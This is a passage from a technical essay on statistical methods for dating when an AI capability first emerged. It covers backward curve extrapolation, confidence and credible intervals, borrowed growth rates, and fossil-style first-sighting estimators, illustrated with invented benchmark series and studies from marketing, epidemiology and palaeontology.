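The early end of the range does not change. Early onset dates require slow growth, which fits the last scores better with a higher ceiling, so the best-fitting ceiling for those dates is the maximum, 100%. The overall best estimate of the ceiling is also 100%. If the true ceiling is 100% too, Wilks's theorem doesn't strictly apply, so it would be sensible to check the threshold by simulation.

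Changing the curve has a larger effect. The maximum-likelihood Gompertz onset, 1.7 years before the first test, is well outside the fixed-ceiling logistic interval. A logistic curve with that onset would fit much worse than the best logistic curve, with a log-likelihood about 19 lower. But the Gompertz curve fits as well as the logistic, so the interval excludes its date only because the calculation assumes that the logistic curve is true.

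Profiling the Gompertz curve gives its own 95% interval, from 2.4 to 1.25 years before the first test. The two intervals don't overlap, but the onset could still lie in the gap between them, because a Richards curve with a shape parameter of 0.5 gives an onset 2.6 years before the first test.

### The Fisher-information approximation

Statistical software often reports a best estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, and a sharper peak gives a smaller standard error.

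For the invented series with a 100% ceiling, the standard error of the onset date is 0.53 years, which gives an interval from 4.7 to 2.7 years before the first test. The profile likelihood gives 5.0 to 2.85 years. The interval based on the standard error is always symmetric around the estimate, but the profile falls more slowly on the early side because reducing the growth rate by a given amount moves the onset date further than increasing it by the same amount.

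The approximation also depends on how we express the date. If we calculate the interval for the logarithm of the time between onset and first test, then convert it back, we get 4.9 to 2.8 years. The profile gives the same interval either way, because expressing the date differently doesn't change how well any curve fits.

These differences are small here, but the approximation is poor when the scores contain little information. With only the last two scores, it gives an interval from 14.6 years before the original first test to 6.6 years after it. The latest dates in that interval make no sense because the models had already scored 87% by then, and the early end is misleading because the scores don't limit how early the date could be.

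Kao and Eisenberg saw a related failure. Their Fisher information matrix had full rank, so no combination of parameters left the likelihood exactly flat near the best fit. The profiles had minima, but these were far too shallow to confine any parameter to a useful range.

Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, point out that the Fisher approximation also introduces error by leaving out part of the curvature. The missing part depends on the model's second derivatives and on the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. Using virus measurements from two people with HIV, they compared Fisher intervals with simulation-based Bayesian intervals. The Fisher intervals were about 25 to 31 times too wide for one patient but only 1% to 8% too wide for the other. Including the missing curvature brought the first patient's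 intervals within about 2% of the simulated ones.

For binomial scores and a logistic curve with a fixed 100% ceiling, the missing part is exactly zero, so this error doesn't affect the invented example. But even the full curvature describes only the area near the best fit, so it can't show what happens several years away from the best onset date. In a model of cell signalling, Wang and Hao found a combination of parameters that was weakly determined but finite by their improved local measure, although its profile flattened out on one side.

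### The bootstrap

A parametric bootstrap simulates many series of scores from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each one and takes the middle 95% of the resulting onset dates as an interval. For the six invented scores, a normal approximation to the refitted slopes and intercepts gives about 5.0 to 2.9 years, very close to the profile likelihood interval.

This method is easy to explain and can handle complicated errors. An analyst with question-level results could also resample whole groups of related questions to account for some of the dependence between them.

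It works poorly when the data barely show growth. If we simulate the last two tests from their fitted rates of 87% and 92%, the second score is no higher than the first in roughly 15% of cases. A logistic curve fitted to such a pair has zero or negative growth, so it has no onset before the tests. These cases should be reported because they are evidence that the scores may not determine an onset date. Discarding them as failed fits would make the interval look more precise than it is.

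### Bayesian intervals and flat likelihoods

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing what we believed about the parameters before seeing the scores. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result gives the posterior, the updated distribution. A 95% credible interval for the date contains 95% of the posterior probability, so the date has a 95% probability of lying within it, given the model and the prior. A 95% confidence interval can't be interpreted this way.

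When the scores are informative, Bayesian and profile intervals are usually similar. When the likelihood is flat, multiplying by it changes nothing, so the posterior has the same shape as the prior:

| Prior for onset before first test | 95% credible interval after a completely flat likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| Any time in the past 10 years, equally probable | 9.75 to 0.25 years |
| Any time in the past 20 years, equally probable | 19.5 to 0.5 years |
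| Normal, centred on 3 years, standard deviation 0.5 | 4.0 to 2.0 years |

The scores contributed nothing to the last interval, even though it looks like a reasonable estimate. As Wang and Hao note, any prior with finite limits guarantees a finite credible interval. Plotting the prior and posterior together would show the problem immediately.

An "uninformative" prior can still influence the estimated onset date, because a prior that is uniform for one parameter can strongly favour certain values of another. Suppose the first score was 40% on a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling. The onset then lies 4.19/r years before the first test, where r is the growth rate per year. A uniform prior on growth rates from 0.5 to 5 per year gives a median onset about 1.5 years before that test, while a uniform prior on the corresponding range of onset dates gives a median of 4.6 years before it.

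Raue and colleagues found a more surprising disagreement in a model of how cells take up the hormone erythropoietin. Four of its parameters were structurally unidentifiable and two were practically unidentifiable. To obtain a usable posterior, they gave each parameter a uniform prior on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They then sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores it through a long sequence of random steps.

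One of the practically unidentifiable parameters had a best-fitting value of about 0.016, but most of the samples were above 1, where the profile had a lower, very long plateau. A profile shows the best fit available at each value, whereas a posterior adds up probability over all parameter combinations that share that value. A long plateau can therefore hold more posterior probability than a taller, narrower peak. After the researchers added data that made every parameter identifiable, the two methods agreed, and the new samples lay close to the original best-fitting value.

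If the prior makes every past date equally probable, however remote, and the likelihood stays flat, the total probability is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1, so there is no posterior. Sampling software may still produce a histogram, but Raue and colleagues warn that the sampler cannot converge then.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that we can sometimes learn about a parameter even when its likelihood is flat. The scores may constrain one parameter, and the prior may link that parameter to another. For example, we might fit one growth rate for scores above 40% and a separate rate for scores below it. The available scores wouldn't directly constrain the lower rate. But if we had good reason to believe that the two rates were similar, learning the upper one would narrow the range for the lower one and so for the onset date. The strength of that conclusion would depend on how well we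 could justify the link.

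## Fixing the growth rate or ceiling from outside evidence

When a benchmark series begins late, most of the uncertainty about the onset date comes from the growth rate, so outside evidence about that rate can narrow the range a lot. The strictest way to use this evidence is to fix the growth rate at the outside value. A looser way is to give the rate a prior distribution, and the loosest is to fit several related series together so that data from each help estimate the growth rates of the others.

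### Fixing one value

For the six invented scores, with a logistic curve and a 100% ceiling, the onset date depends on the fixed rate as follows:

| Growth rate fixed at | Onset before first test | Drop in log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 per year | 4.9 years | 1.8 |
| 1.13 per year | 3.7 years | 0 |
| 1.5 per year | 2.6 years | 3.9 |

Fixing the rate at 1.13 cuts the 95% margin from about a year either way to about 0.2 years, but this narrower margin is correct only if the rate is exact. The last column provides a partial check on the rate. The scores are barely compatible with a rate of 0.9 under the 1.92 cutoff, and they are evidence against a rate of 1.5.

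That check assumes one growth rate for the whole curve. An analyst could instead estimate the rate after the first test from the scores and use the outside rate only for the period before it. The fitted curve is at about 40% at the first test, so the onset is 4.21/r years earlier, where r is the outside rate. A rate of 0.8 gives 5.3 years and a rate of 1.5 gives 2.8 years. The analyst can't test either rate against the scores, because none of them comes from that earlier period.

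An analyst can also fix the ceiling, ideally after inspecting the benchmark's questions. With the growth rate free to change, lowering the ceiling to 95% moved the maximum-likelihood onset later, to 3.1 years before the first test. With the rate fixed at 1.13, the same change moves the onset slightly earlier, to about 3.85 years before the first test, because growth can no longer speed up to fit the lower ceiling. A borrowed rate should therefore come from a fit that treated the ceiling in the same way.

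### How an error in the rate affects the date

On the log-odds scale, a fixed growth rate sets the slope of the line, and the scores only have to set its height. They determine the height best at an average test date t̄, which gives more weight to scores near 50%. If the fitted log-odds at t̄ are x̄ and the threshold's log-odds are x_c, the onset date is

τ = t̄ − (x̄ − x_c)/r.

In the example, t̄ is 0.95 years after the first test, x̄ is 0.686 and x_c is −4.595, so τ = 0.95 − 5.28/r.

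Let D be the time from onset to t̄, which is (x̄ − x_c)/r, or 4.67 years at a rate of 1.13. Differentiating τ with respect to r gives (x̄ − x_c)/r², which equals D/r. For a small error Δr in the rate, the error in the date is therefore

Δτ ≈ D · (Δr/r).

A 10% error in the rate moves the onset by about 10% of 4.67 years, or nearly half a year. If the outside rate's error is independent of the chance errors in the scores, their variances add:

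SE(τ)² ≈ (SE(x̄)/r)² + D² · (SE(r)/r)².

The first term comes from the scores and shrinks as the tests get longer. In the example, its square root is 0.086 years. Longer tests don't reduce the second term, so if the outside rate has a standard error of 10%, the 95% margin stays above 0.9 years however many questions each test contains.

A higher threshold reduces D, which makes the date less sensitive to the rate. For the 10% crossing, D is 2.55 years, and a 10% error in the rate moves the date by about three months.

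### Using the outside rate as a prior

A maximum-likelihood fit to the six scores already estimates the growth rate with a standard error of about 0.13, or 11%. Fixing the rate discards this information, whereas a prior combines it with the outside evidence. If the estimates from the scores and the outside evidence both have roughly normal errors, the combined rate is their average, each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error.

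The table compares the two methods when the outside rate is 1.13. Its middle column includes the outside rate's uncertainty but leaves out the scores' evidence about the rate.

| Standard error of the outside rate | 95% margin, outside rate only | 95% margin, prior plus scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.17 years | 0.17 years |
| 5% | 0.49 years | 0.45 years |
| 10% | 0.93 years | 0.70 years |
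| 20% | 1.84 years | 0.91 years |
| No outside rate | – | 1.04 years |

If the outside growth rate is uncertain by more than about 11%, using it alone is worse than using no outside evidence. Using the rate as a prior helps a little even when its standard error is 20%.

The outside value will rarely match the scores this closely. Suppose similar benchmarks give a rate of 1.30 with a standard error of 0.13. The combined rate is then about 1.21, and the estimated onset is 3.4 years before the first test, with a 95% range of roughly 4.1 to 2.7 years.

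Averaging makes little sense if the two sources clearly disagree. A prior of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.1 would give a combined rate of about 1.67, which fits neither the prior nor the scores. The combined standard error would still be only 0.08, because the normal formula does not account for the disagreement. In such cases, the analyst should find out why the rates differ before combining them.

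### Missing early sales

Marketing researchers have long borrowed growth rates from older products, usually with the Bass model. The model comes from a 1969 paper, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many extensions. Its basic equation is

dY/dt = (p + q · Y/m) · (m − Y),

where Y is the number of buyers so far, m the eventual total, p the innovation rate for independent buyers and q the imitation rate for those who follow others. According to *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers, a lower p means a longer wait before sales take off.

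Sales records often begin years after a product's launch. The missing early sales can make the time from launch to peak sales look much too short, according to a summary of Jiang, Bass and Bass (2006) in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013). The 2006 paper, *The Virtual Bass Model and the Left-Hand Data-Truncation Bias*, proposed a correction and published adjusted values of the Bass model's p and q for 39 products.

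The Bass equation shows where the bias comes from and what any correction needs. Let F₀ be the share of eventual buyers who had already bought when the records began. If we subtract those buyers from both Y and m, the remaining sales follow another Bass curve exactly, with these parameters:

- p* = p + q · F₀
- q* = q · (1 − F₀)
- m* = m · (1 − F₀)

An analyst who mistakes the first recorded year for the launch year will therefore get a perfect fit with the wrong values. For example, a product with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per year reaches peak sales nine years after launch. If the records begin four years after launch, they miss about 9% of buyers. The fitted innovation rate, p, is then 0.047, almost five times too high, and sales appear to peak five years after launch instead of nine.

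Van den Bulte and Lilien found the opposite pattern when the end of the record was missing. As they added later sales, the estimated innovation rate, p, rose by about 15% for every 10% increase in the number of buyers so far. Records that stop early thus tend to make p too low and the imitation rate, q, too high.

The three fitted values p*, q* and m* can't determine the four unknowns p, q, m and F₀, so a correction needs one more fact. The launch date is enough, and so is the number of sales before the records began. If the records start t₀ years after launch, we can write s = p* + q* and E = exp(−s · t₀), and the true innovation rate is

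p = p* · s · E / (s − p* · (1 − E)).

The imitation rate is then q = s − p. In the example, this recovers 0.01 and 0.4.

A late benchmark series has a different gap. The first score already shows how far up the curve the models are, but the starting date is unknown. With p and q from elsewhere, we can solve the Bass curve for the time since it left zero:

t₀ = ln[(1 + (q/p) · F₀) / (1 − F₀)] / (p + q).

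Unlike a logistic curve, a Bass curve with a positive p starts from zero on a definite date. With q = 1.13 and a first score of 40% of the ceiling, the curve starts 3.8 years before the first test if p is 0.01, and 5.9 years before if p is 0.001. The scores from 40% upward hardly differ between these cases, so p would have to come from outside evidence.

### Borrowed rates in practice

Goodwin and colleagues tested how well borrowed values work. They fitted a Bass curve to sales up to 1995 for each of 23 electronic products launched in the United States before that year, then used the resulting p and q to predict annual sales of 21 later products, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. They took the eventual market size m from the later products' own sales instead of estimating it in advance, so a real forecast would probably have done worse.

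They measured the average absolute error as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales:

| Source of p and q | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| The product's own sales, known in hindsight | 13.7% |
| The best single older product, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
| Most similar older product | 64.9% |
| Average of nine products from Jiang and colleagues | 69.0% |
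| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% |

The values from Jiang and colleagues did no better than a random older product, even though they had been corrected for missing early sales, partly because imitation rates had risen. Goodwin and colleagues estimated an average increase of 0.485 between the two groups of products, after allowing for the length of each sales record. The published values for older products were too low by 0.19 on average.

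Similarity was hard to judge too. The researchers compared products on 13 attributes, such as portability and price relative to income, but using the most similar older product was not significantly better than using a random one. Averaging several products helped more, and most of the gain came from the first five or six. Across 54 products in five broad groups, including farm and medical equipment, they found no significant differences in p or q between the groups. The equivalent for benchmarks would be borrowing a growth rate from another benchmark just because both are labelled "coding".

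### Borrowing the parameter that the data lack

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, studied how soon the parameters of a Bass curve or an epidemic model can be learned. Even a very short stretch of the curve would determine all of them if the data were perfect, but random variation makes the eventual number of buyers or infections, N, much harder to learn than the growth rate.

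After m purchases or infections, any unbiased estimate of N, the size of the market or susceptible population, has an expected squared relative error at least on the order of N²/m³. The error becomes small only when m is well above N^(2/3). For a product with a million eventual buyers, m must be well above 10,000 purchases, or 1% of the market.

While growth is nearly exponential, the time needed to reach a given number of adopters is proportional to the logarithm of that number, so reaching N^(2/3) takes two-thirds as long as reaching N would if that growth continued. When imitation drives adoption, an analyst therefore has to wait at least two-thirds of the time until sales growth peaks.

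Baek and colleagues found the same difficulty in regional records of flu-like illness in the United States. About half of the fits made two-thirds of the way to the peak misjudged the peak number of infections by more than 50%, as did around 40% of those made at the peak. When Baek and colleagues fixed N at the value estimated from the whole season, almost 90% of the fits made at the two-thirds point were within 50% of the actual peak number. That value was available only in hindsight, so this result is the best case for fixing N from outside evidence.

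For COVID-19, the researchers estimated N using only data available at the time. The epidemic reached different parts of the United States at different times between March and May 2020, so they estimated N in places where new infections had already peaked, then used local characteristics to predict it elsewhere. Early in the outbreak, this gave much better forecasts than fitting each place separately. For total infections, the advantage disappeared as more data came in.

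Their data lacked the ceiling. When a benchmark series starts late and lacks the early growth rate instead, the equivalent fix is to take that rate from other benchmarks that recorded the first few percentage points.

### Estimating several series together

A hierarchical model shares information across benchmarks as part of the fit. It gives each benchmark its own growth rate but assumes that these rates come from a shared distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ω. The data from all the benchmarks determine μ and ω, and the shared distribution acts as a prior for each rate.

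If a benchmark's own scores give its growth rate with standard error s, the combined estimate puts a weight of

ω² / (ω² + s²)

on that rate and the rest on the group mean. Suppose related benchmarks with complete records have a mean rate of 1.2 and a spread of 0.3, and we know both numbers well. The full six-score series would keep about 85% of the weight on its own rate. If only the last two scores (87% and 92%) existed, their own rate would get just 9%.

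Profile likelihood gave no earliest onset date from those two scores alone. Combining them with the group gives a best estimate of 3.4 years before the original first test, with a 95% range of roughly 8.5 to 1.6 years. The range now has an earliest date, but that limit comes almost entirely from the other benchmarks. With only three or four related benchmarks, ω would be very uncertain, so the range should be wider.

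Pooling sometimes works even if no individual series can determine its own parameters. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (Cassidy, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lavielle and Aarons showing that a model can be unidentifiable for each patient but identifiable for the population. Cassidy and colleagues tested two medical models on data simulated for 15 patients each. They started every fit from 100 different guesses and compared the ten best results.

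The first model describes how chemotherapy reduces the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. One patient's blood counts can't determine all of its parameters, even in principle. With 15 patients, the best fits gave similar enough population distributions that Cassidy and colleagues called the model identifiable. The test was idealised because the simulated counts had no measurement noise. The three best fits also differed by about 70 log-likelihood units, which is a large difference if they all reached the same peak.

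The second model describes HIV levels in the blood, starting from the first measurable level, which comes some time after infection. Pooling failed for the rate at which infected cells produce virus and for the initial number of cells available for infection. All ten fits matched the data almost equally well, but their distributions for these two parameters sometimes barely overlapped. The fits did agree on the infection rate and the death rate of infected cells.

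Late benchmark series could fail in the same way if they all lack the same part of the curve. Combining 20 benchmarks that each start at a score of 40% would give a precise average growth rate for scores above 40%. We couldn't use it to estimate growth at lower scores unless we assumed that the two growth rates are related.

### Fixed slopes and anchors in AI measurement

AI researchers also fix parameters when data are missing. Fitting a model's time horizon normally requires its results on individual tasks, but for many benchmarks only an overall score is available. An analyst can calculate a horizon from that score by assuming a slope b, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, provided they know how the task lengths are distributed. METR's researchers have done this for benchmarks without question-level results.

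The assumed slope matters most when scores are very low or very high. In an invented benchmark, equal numbers of tasks take a person 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes. A model that solves half of them has a 50% horizon of 8 minutes whatever the slope, because the task lengths are symmetric around 8 minutes on a log scale. If the model solves only 10%, its horizon is about 36 seconds with a slope of 1 per doubling of task length, and about 12 seconds with a slope of 0.5. If horizons double every four months, the difference is more than six months of progress. A slope that works well when a model solves half the benchmark can therefore give an inaccurate date for when a skill first emerged.

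Researchers also hold some benchmarks fixed to link older and newer models on one capability scale. Fixing a single benchmark's difficulty and slope can just set the scale's units, as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande. Fixing several adds an assumption about their relative difficulties and slopes, which then influences every other estimate.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used ten such anchor benchmarks to study how fast AI prices fell at constant quality. Each anchor had at least ten scores on either side of 1 July 2024 and still distinguished between the newer models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting the other benchmarks, for a total of 4,605 scores from 782 models. This stops new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the link between older and newer models, but any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

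Zhu could check nine of the anchors for changes in behavior between older and newer models. Six showed changes consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three treatments of measurement error. Under the third it shrank by 0.17, with an interval that included zero.

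Backward extrapolation depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so it has the same problem. Faulty anchors that stretch one period of the scale more than another cause errors, because the analyst then combines a slope measured on recent models with a distorted speed of progress for earlier ones. A high correlation between rankings can't rule out this uneven stretching, because rankings only reflect order. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not affect the estimate, because each benchmark's slope would shrink by the same factor as the speed of general progress grew.

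### When a borrowed rate transfers

A growth rate borrowed from another series has to be on the same scale as the rate it replaces. A Gompertz rate can't replace a logistic one, and a rate for individual steps can't replace a rate for complete tasks. If a task needs five independent steps with equal success rates, a 1% relative improvement in each step raises the success rate for the whole task by about 5% in relative terms. The outside series should also have the same correction for guessing and the same limits on tokens, tools and attempts.

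An outside growth rate should also cover the period before the first test. The easiest rates to find describe recent models, and if progress has sped up, a recent rate makes the estimated onset too late. In the invented series, using the observed rate of 1.13 for the missing period when the true rate was 0.8 would put the onset about a year and a half too late.

It is harder to decide in advance whether two kinds of task are similar enough, as the failure of the "most similar" product in Goodwin and colleagues' study suggests. One way to check is to collect benchmarks with complete records, hide all scores below 40% on one of them, and estimate its onset date using the average growth rate of the others. Repeating this for each benchmark gives the typical error in onset dates estimated from borrowed rates. That error is a better basis for the prior's width than the standard error of the average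 rate, which becomes very small with many benchmarks even if their rates differ widely.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An outside rate adds information only if it comes from evidence other than the scores being fitted. Suppose an analyst estimates the rate of 1.13 and its standard error from the six scores, uses them as a prior, and then fits the same six scores again. The 95% margin for the onset falls from 1.04 to about 0.75 years, but only because the analyst has counted the scores twice.

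Using the same scores twice is harder to notice when the growth rate comes from a combined capability index. If the index includes the benchmark being dated, that benchmark's scores have already influenced the estimate of its slope and, to a lesser extent, the estimated speed of general progress. The analyst should refit the index without that benchmark to estimate the speed of progress. The benchmark's slope then has to come from other benchmarks or from its own scores. If it comes from its own scores, they can't also serve as separate evidence about the growth rate.

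Using the same models on different benchmarks is less serious, and sometimes unavoidable, because a growth rate for a given period has to come from models released in that period. Chance errors on separate sets of questions are largely independent, but one unusually strong release can make growth look faster on every benchmark, and so can a developer's decision to train heavily on test-like questions. Ten benchmarks that all show the same jump for the same model therefore provide much less information about the growth rate than ten independent estimates would. Removing one model at a time from all the series is a simple way to check how much the borrowed rate depends on any single model.

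## Estimating the start from the dates of first recorded successes

All the estimates so far extend a curve backward from benchmark scores. Palaeontologists often have only the ages of a few fossils, and they use the spacing between those ages to estimate how long a species existed before the oldest fossil. The same formulas could estimate how long an AI capability existed before its first recorded success. They don't require a growth rate or ceiling, but they work only if people were already testing for the capability before that success.

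### The fossil-range bound

The oldest known fossil of a species is almost certainly younger than the species itself. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, worked out how much earlier the species could have begun if its fossils fall at random, and equally densely, throughout its existence. Gingerich and Uhen (1998), in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*, derive the formula in a few steps:

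1. Suppose n finds span R years, and the species began D years before the most recent find.
2. The most recent find marks one end of the span. Each of the other n − 1 finds had a probability of R/D of falling inside it.
3. The probability that all of them did is (R/D)^(n − 1).
4. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest plausible D. Subtracting R leaves the 95% bound on the unseen stretch before the first find:

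R · (0.05^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1).

The bound shrinks quickly as finds accumulate:

| Number of finds | 95% bound, as a multiple of the observed span |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.17 |

For a best estimate, Strauss and Sadler move the start back by the average gap between finds, R/(n − 1).

Suppose that six AI models, released on the first day of January 2024, December 2024, January 2025, October 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, each solve a very hard mathematics problem. The span is 2.5 years, so the bound is about 2.05 years before the first success, in mid-December 2021. The average gap is six months, so the best estimate is six months before the first success, on 1 July 2023.

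The six benchmark scores from earlier sections also span 2.5 years, but the formula doesn't apply to them because their spacing comes from a testing schedule. *When to apply confidence intervals*, a post on a palaeontology mailing list, suggests a rough check of whether the standard deviation of the gaps is about equal to their mean. Tests held exactly every six months fail this check because their gaps have a standard deviation of zero. The gaps between the six mathematical successes have a mean of 6 months and a standard deviation of 4.7 months, which is acceptable, though five gaps are too few for a strong test.

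### Records that thin out toward the start

Early models succeed less often than later ones, so recorded successes should be sparser near the beginning. Solow (2003) warns in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed* that a 95% bound can then contain the true endpoint far less than 95% of the time. For example, if the rate of successes rises linearly from zero, the bound from six records contains the true start only about 68% of the time.

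The result can depend heavily on the assumed sighting rate, as it does for the Caribbean monk seal. *Missing and presumed lost* (Smith and Solow, 2012) uses five sightings from 1915 to 1952 to assess whether the species could still have existed in 2011. The first sighting marks the start of the record. If the seals had survived and the sighting rate had stayed constant, the probability that all four later sightings would fall by 1952 was (37/96)^4, or 2.2%. If the rate had been declining exponentially, the probability of such a long gap after the last sighting was 17%. The same sightings are therefore fairly strong evidence of extinction under a constant rate but not under a declining one.

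Optimal linear estimation (OLE) uses the records themselves to estimate how quickly they thin out. Roberts and Solow proposed it for dating extinctions, but it can also estimate when something began. It relies on extreme-value theory, the mathematics of largest and smallest values. If a process has a definite start, its earliest few records follow approximately the same type of distribution, regardless of how the later ones are distributed.

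The method uses the k earliest records. If dᵢ is the time from the first record to the i-th, and R is the time from the first to the k-th, the shape parameter is

v = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(R/dᵢ), summed from i = 2 to k − 1.

A value of 1 means that the rate of records was constant from the start. A value of 0.5 means that it rose from zero in a straight line, and smaller values mean even sparser early records. The estimated start is a weighted sum of the k dates, with weights that depend on v and add up to 1. The 95% bound on the unseen stretch is

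R · c/(1 − c), where c = (k/ln 20)^(−v).

For the six invented successes, v is 0.52. The first date gets a weight of 1.22, the last gets −0.70, and the four between them get small positive weights. These weights put the estimate earlier than the first recorded success.

| Method | Best estimate of the start | 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fossil-range formula | July 2023 | December 2021 |
| Optimal linear estimation | November 2022 | March 2018 |

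The OLE bound is 5.8 years before the first success, nearly three times as far back as the fossil-range bound. It would be the safer choice if successes really were rarer closer to the start, but six dates are too few to show that. Even if the true rate were constant, v would be 0.52 or lower about a quarter of the time.

Using more records gives a steadier estimate of v, but extreme-value theory covers only the earliest ones. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024) report in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* that most studies therefore use between 5 and 10.

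### Dating the first cases of COVID-19

In *Dating first cases of COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Rossman and Jarić made the best-known use of OLE to estimate when something recent began. They took daily case reports for 203 countries and territories from the website Worldometer. For China, they used a published dataset of early patients because Worldometer's figures didn't go back to the first verified cases. They treated all cases reported in a country on the same day as one "case day", because the cases might be related, and applied OLE to the earliest 5 to 10 case days.

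The most likely date for the first case in China was 17 November 2019, with a 95% bound of 4 October. Officials had identified the first case in early December.

Genetic dating instead uses mutations, which viruses accumulate at a roughly steady rate. Researchers can estimate from the differences between genomes when their common ancestor existed. In *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021) combined this method with simulated epidemics and placed the first case between mid-October and mid-November. *An Evolutionary Portrait of the Progenitor SARS-CoV-2 and Its Dominant Offshoots* reconstructed an ancestral genome that differed from the reference genome at three positions. At the estimated mutation rates, those differences took 5.8 to 8.1 weeks to arise. If the first patient carried that ancestral virus, the first case occurred between late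 October and mid-November.

The OLE date is at the late end of both genetic ranges. Part of the difference may arise because OLE estimates when the first case would have shown up in reports, which is later than infection by at least the incubation period.

Nobody knows the true date in China, so this agreement is only partial support for the method. Roberts and colleagues could also compare some of their other estimates with cases that doctors or laboratories found later:

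| Country | OLE estimate | 95% bound | Early evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand | 7 January 2020 | 22 December 2019 | Infected traveller identified on 8 January |
| United States | 16 January 2020 | 3 January 2020 | Patient fell ill on 31 January |
| France | 19 January 2020 | 4 January 2020 | Hospital patient on 27 December |
| Italy | 20 February 2020 | 16 February 2020 | Virus in wastewater from 18 December |

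The French patient came to hospital eight days before the bound. The Italian estimate is later than the country's first confirmed case, on 31 January, because Roberts and colleagues had removed that case. A statistical test had marked it as too early to belong with the rest, and they wanted to date the outbreak that took hold, not isolated arrivals. Including that one case moves the Italian estimate seven weeks earlier, to 1 January 2020, and the bound more than six months earlier, to 10 August 2019.

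The estimated origin of stone-tool making is equally sensitive to one early record. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* used OLE to date the start of the Oldowan, an early tradition of flaked stone tools, to between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Adding one site, Lomekwi 3, moved the estimated origin of flaked tools back to 3.89 million years ago.

A disputed early success could cause the same problem in an AI record. The test that Roberts and colleagues used would be little help with so few dates. If an earlier success were added to the six invented ones, it would count as exceptional at the 5% level only if it came nearly eight years before the others.

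### What would count as a record for AI

A recorded success is useful only if it has a date and someone other than the developer has checked it, including whether the answer could have been in the training data. The tasks must also be comparable. If one model solves a school-level problem and another solves a research problem, the gap between their dates has no clear meaning.

A list of unsolved problems is a poor source of first-success dates because each problem can be solved for the first time only once, and the easiest will probably be solved first. McCrea and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in campaigns against invasive species, where trapping an animal records a sighting but also removes the animal from the population. A better source is a fixed set of tasks given to every model, with each model's first success dated by that model's release.

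Each record should also provide separate evidence. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, estimated when *Homo sapiens* began making one type of stone tool in France and northern Spain. They had 28 radiocarbon dates from ten sites but estimated the start from only the oldest date at each of nine sites. Several dates from one cave mostly show that people lived in that cave. They also repeated the calculation 10,000 times with dates resampled from their uncertainty ranges. The same resampling would work equally well for models with uncertain release dates.

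Successes often arrive in clusters because one strong release can solve many tasks within a week. Suppose the six invented models solved 20 tasks over the same 2.5 years. Treating these as 20 independent records would shrink the fossil-range bound from two years to five months, even though no models were added. Counting each model as one record can also overstate the number of independent records. If the January 2025 and November 2025 models were minor updates of those released a month before, there would be only four independent records, and the bound would grow to 4.3 years.

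Merging successes by date, as Roberts and colleagues did, removes only some of this dependence. It can combine successes from unrelated models that two developers released on the same day, and it can count versions of one model separately if they appeared months apart. Grouping by underlying model is more accurate when developers disclose which models share one. A publicised success can also prompt other teams to try the same tasks, so successes can cluster even when the models are unrelated.

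### If nobody was testing

Smith and Solow treat the rate of sightings as roughly proportional to a species' abundance multiplied by the effort people put into looking for it. For AI, the rate of recorded successes depends on how often models succeed at the task, how many attempts testers make, and how many of the results they check and publish, and it is zero if any of these is zero.

Suppose models had been able to solve the mathematics problems since 2020, but nobody gave them any until July 2023. The six successes would be the same, so the fossil-range formula would still give a best estimate of 1 July 2023, the date testing began, and a 95% bound of December 2021. Both dates would be too late. More records would only give a more precise date for the start of testing.

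AI testing is likely to start late, just as benchmarks do. *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges* lists uniform collecting effort among the most important assumptions of the fossil method, and fossil collectors break it too. Strauss and Sadler illustrated their formula with ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. When Sadler later searched more thoroughly near the top of the ammonites' range, he found some above their previous limits.

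*Experimentally testing the accuracy of an extinction estimator* (Worsfold, Clements and colleagues, 2013) tested OLE on single-celled organisms in laboratory dishes, where the researchers could observe the true extinction dates, and then simulated different search patterns. OLE was generally accurate, but it could date extinction too early or too late. Changes in search effort affected its accuracy, which was particularly poor when searches were irregular and effort fell as extinction approached. With time reversed, that pattern resembles the usual history of AI testing, which has few attempts near the start and many more later.

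OLE also assumes a definite start, which a logistic curve doesn't have. The date of the earliest success on such a curve depends on how many attempts people make. With a growth rate of 1.13 per year, ten times as many attempts would produce the same pattern of early successes about two years sooner. An OLE date is therefore closer in meaning to "first success under strong elicitation" than to the date when the curve crosses 1%.

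### Correcting for changing effort

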